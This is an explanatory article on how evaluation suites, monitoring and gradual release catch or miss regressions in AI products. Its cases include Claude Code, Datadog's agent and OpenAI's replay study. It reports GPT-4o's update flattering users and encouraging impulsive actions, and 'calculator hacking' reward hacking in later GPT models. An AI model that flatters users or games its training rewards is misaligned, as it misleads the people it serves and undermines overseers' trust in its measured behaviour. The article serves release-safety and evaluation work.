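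The overlap between the three changes delayed the diagnosis. They affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general, inconsistent decline. Anthropic started investigating in early March, but at first it couldn't distinguish the complaints from the usual variation in feedback, and neither its evaluations nor its staff's own use reproduced the problems.

### The GPT-4o update

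A year earlier, an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, had made it markedly sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed the company's checks.

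OpenAI had run automated evaluations of the new version's mathematics, coding, chat quality, personality and general usefulness, with generally good results. Its safety evaluations could block a release, but they mostly covered direct harm by malicious users and some high-stakes subjects such as suicide. A small group of users tried the new version in an A/B test and seemed to like it.

No release test measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but the release process didn't yet include their work. Expert testers, who talk to each new model before launch, hadn't received instructions to look for sycophancy either, but some still said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Managers weighed these impressions against the good figures and released the update. OpenAI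 later called this the wrong decision.

The update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI believes weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The A/B test also relied on ratings and preferences. If users tend to reward agreement, both the training and the test would favour a more agreeable model, so the test was a poor check for sycophancy.

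The developer's prompt may also have contributed. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, as saying that the update first launched with a system message that had unintended effects. OpenAI first responded by changing the prompt, late on the Sunday after the release. It started restoring the old model on Monday, and the rollback took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then began adding sycophancy evaluations to its release process. It committed to blocking releases over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even if the only evidence is a tester's judgment and the A/B results look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let volunteers try some updates early.

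Two of these four failures had warnings before release. Tests measured a small loss from Claude Code's effort setting, and testers were uneasy about GPT-4o, but each company found other evidence more persuasive. A larger suite would have helped with the length limit, and also with GPT-4o if it had included sycophancy. Preventing the effort setting failure would have required a better decision about how much loss was acceptable.

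### A regression that a full suite caught

A well-documented case of a suite stopping a bad public release is harder to find. Barton describes the closest one, from the monitoring software company Datadog, in *How we built a real-world evaluation platform for autonomous SRE agents*. Datadog's agent investigates faults in customers' computer systems by searching logs, measurements and other records.

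Early in development, the team had the agent start each investigation with the name of the affected service. This worked in a handful of test cases, but it also brought in a lot of irrelevant information and made other kinds of investigation worse. No test failed, and the team found out only when staff noticed that the agent was missing the causes of many faults.

Datadog then built a suite from real incidents. Each scenario contains the known cause, which the agent can't see, and a reconstruction of the records available at the time. Engineers run relevant parts of the suite while they work, and the full suite every week. Later, when staff were already trying out a new way for the agent to choose its tools, the results looked very good on a small subset of scenarios, but the full suite showed a regression.

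Barton gives no figures for this regression and doesn't say what Datadog did about it. As with Claude Code's length limit, the change passed a narrow set of tests and a broader set revealed the harm, but Datadog ran the broader set while only its own staff were using the change. Verint's rejection of Amazon's Nova Lite is a weaker example of a suite catching a regression, because those tests didn't show that the model would have done any harm.

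The same account shows how a large suite can mislead. Datadog's first scenarios included only the records connected to each fault, and the agent did better on them than in real investigations. The team rebuilt the scenarios to include unrelated services and background errors, and the pass rate fell by about 11%. The number of scenarios also fell by 35%, because the original records for many of them had expired. A refund assistant's suite would have the same flaw if each test account contained only the disputed order, since real customers may have dozens.

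### Do suites catch only yesterday's failures?

Teams write many of their scenarios after something has gone wrong, but a suite can still catch new failures. Each scenario records a behaviour that should continue, so it can catch a change that breaks that behaviour in a way nobody foresaw. For example, the harm from Claude Code's length limit, a new instruction, showed up in an evaluation that doesn't seem to have been written with length limits in mind. Suites offer much less protection for behaviours that no scenario covers, such as GPT-4o's sycophancy.

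*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, provides some evidence on whether these suites catch regressions. OpenAI keeps a set of prompts that have led its models to misbehave in the past. The researchers compared this set with a method that replays ordinary conversations. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, removed everything after one of the user's messages, and had the new model write the next reply. They then used a language model to check the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and compared the results with what happened after release.

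Some kinds of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common with a new model. In 13 such cases, both replayed conversations and prompts from past failures could be used to predict the direction of the change. The replayed conversations gave the right direction 12 times, while the prompts did so 7 times, about what chance would give.

A collection of past failures can be a poor guide to how a new model will behave in general. OpenAI chose those prompts because they were difficult, but they can still show whether a model repeats the same mistakes. A shop can test Omar's case to find out whether his exchange problem has returned. To estimate how often the new assistant will make any serious mistake, the shop should replay a random sample of recent conversations.

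For GPT-5.4, replay was no more accurate on average than assuming that each rate would stay the same, partly because many rates hardly changed. Its largest error was for "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in what its training rewards. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real conditions, especially where the model uses tools.

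Replay can also uncover problems nobody has identified yet, because a judge can look through ordinary replies for anything unusual. The researchers found that such a search would have revealed calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model where it first appeared. This is the kind of failure a suite of fixed scenarios is least likely to catch. For the refund assistant, each replay would need a copy of the order database as it was during the original conversation. The replay would also show only the assistant's next reply, not how the customer would have responded.

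### Suites beside monitoring and gradual release

Defenders of suites can accept that they miss new kinds of failure, because a suite is only one of several safeguards. Anthropic compares these safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, because when a problem gets through a hole in one, the next may stop it. Its guide describes the strengths and weaknesses of each method, and the table adds gradual release, in which a small share of users gets the new version first.

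| Method | What it offers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario suite | Finds problems before users meet them; can run after every change | Gives false confidence if it doesn't resemble real use |
| Gradual release or A/B test | Limits the harm and measures real outcomes | Can take days or weeks; may measure the wrong thing |
| Monitoring | Covers real use at full scale | Users are already affected; nobody has labelled the right answers |
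| User reports | Reveal problems nobody expected, with real examples | Few people write, and they rarely explain the cause |
| Reading transcripts | Finds subtle problems | Slow, with uneven coverage |

Monitoring works best for problems that a program can count, such as errors and delays, and a fluent wrong answer causes neither. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compared incidents in Microsoft's generative AI services with those in its other cloud services. People rather than automatic monitors reported 38.3% of the incidents in the AI services, compared with 13.7% in the others. The monitors for the AI services also raised more false alarms (11.0% compared with 3.8%).

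Those figures cover June 2020 to February 2024, and nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview, so monitoring may have improved since. The researchers also note that many of the monitors were adapted from tools for other kinds of service, and that users were often the ones who noticed bad output from a model.

Some faults in a model's behaviour cause changes that are easy to count. Claude Code's caching error caused requests to miss the stored copies of their conversations. An alarm on the number of such misses after a pause might have detected the error within hours, without anyone judging replies. When a team changes part of its tool, it can identify which numbers should stay the same and monitor them during the release.

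A second safeguard adds less protection if it tends to miss the same harmful changes as the first. Suppose a test suite and a gradual release each miss 30% of harmful changes. If their misses are independent, 9% of harmful changes get past both, but if they miss the same changes, 30% do. The GPT-4o update passed automated evaluations and a trial with real users because neither measured sycophancy. The expert testers were more useful because they weren't limited to a fixed list of measures.

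A gradual release also depends on somebody noticing the harm in a small group. Suppose a shop gives its new assistant to 1% of customers, who together have 1,000 conversations a day, and a fault affects one conversation in 500. About two customers a day will encounter the fault, and they may not complain. The shop would do better to read transcripts of the kinds of conversation the change was most likely to affect than to wait longer. It can also run its suite on the new version during the release, since the suite can repeat a rare situation as often as needed.

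User reports eventually led to the repairs in Claude Code, and Anthropic credits people who sent specific, reproducible examples. But the lower effort setting stayed in place for almost five weeks. OpenAI recognized its problem within two days of completing the release, probably because sycophancy showed in many conversations, while Claude Code's caching error affected only sessions that people had left and resumed.

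### Is there controlled evidence?

None of these studies or company accounts compares the number of incidents with and without a suite under controlled conditions. They show that suites can detect harmful changes and can miss them, but not whether using one reduces incidents, or by how much. A simple comparison between companies would be hard to interpret, because a company with a careful suite probably also has better monitoring and so may record more incidents than a careless one while having fewer. A fairer study would randomly assign similar teams, or similar changes, to release with or without a suite, and monitor them all in the same way. It would have to follow many releases because serious incidents are rare.

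Anthropic's *Continuous evals in CI* suggests comparing the regressions caught before release with those found in production. A single team can easily do this, but the result depends on how well the team detects problems in production. Suppose the shop's suite catches 12 regressions in a year and customers report 3 others, so the suite caught 80% of the known ones. The next year the suite again catches 12, but better monitoring raises the number found in production to 12. The share drops to 50%, even if the suite works as well as before.

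A team can also test its suite on old incidents. For each one, it restores the faulty version of the tool, sets aside every scenario it wrote because of that incident, and runs the rest. If the remaining scenarios catch most of the faults, the suite can detect more than the failures it was built from. The team should also run the same scenarios on the version from just before each incident, because some would have failed by chance anyway. It has to do both runs before the provider retires the model those versions used.
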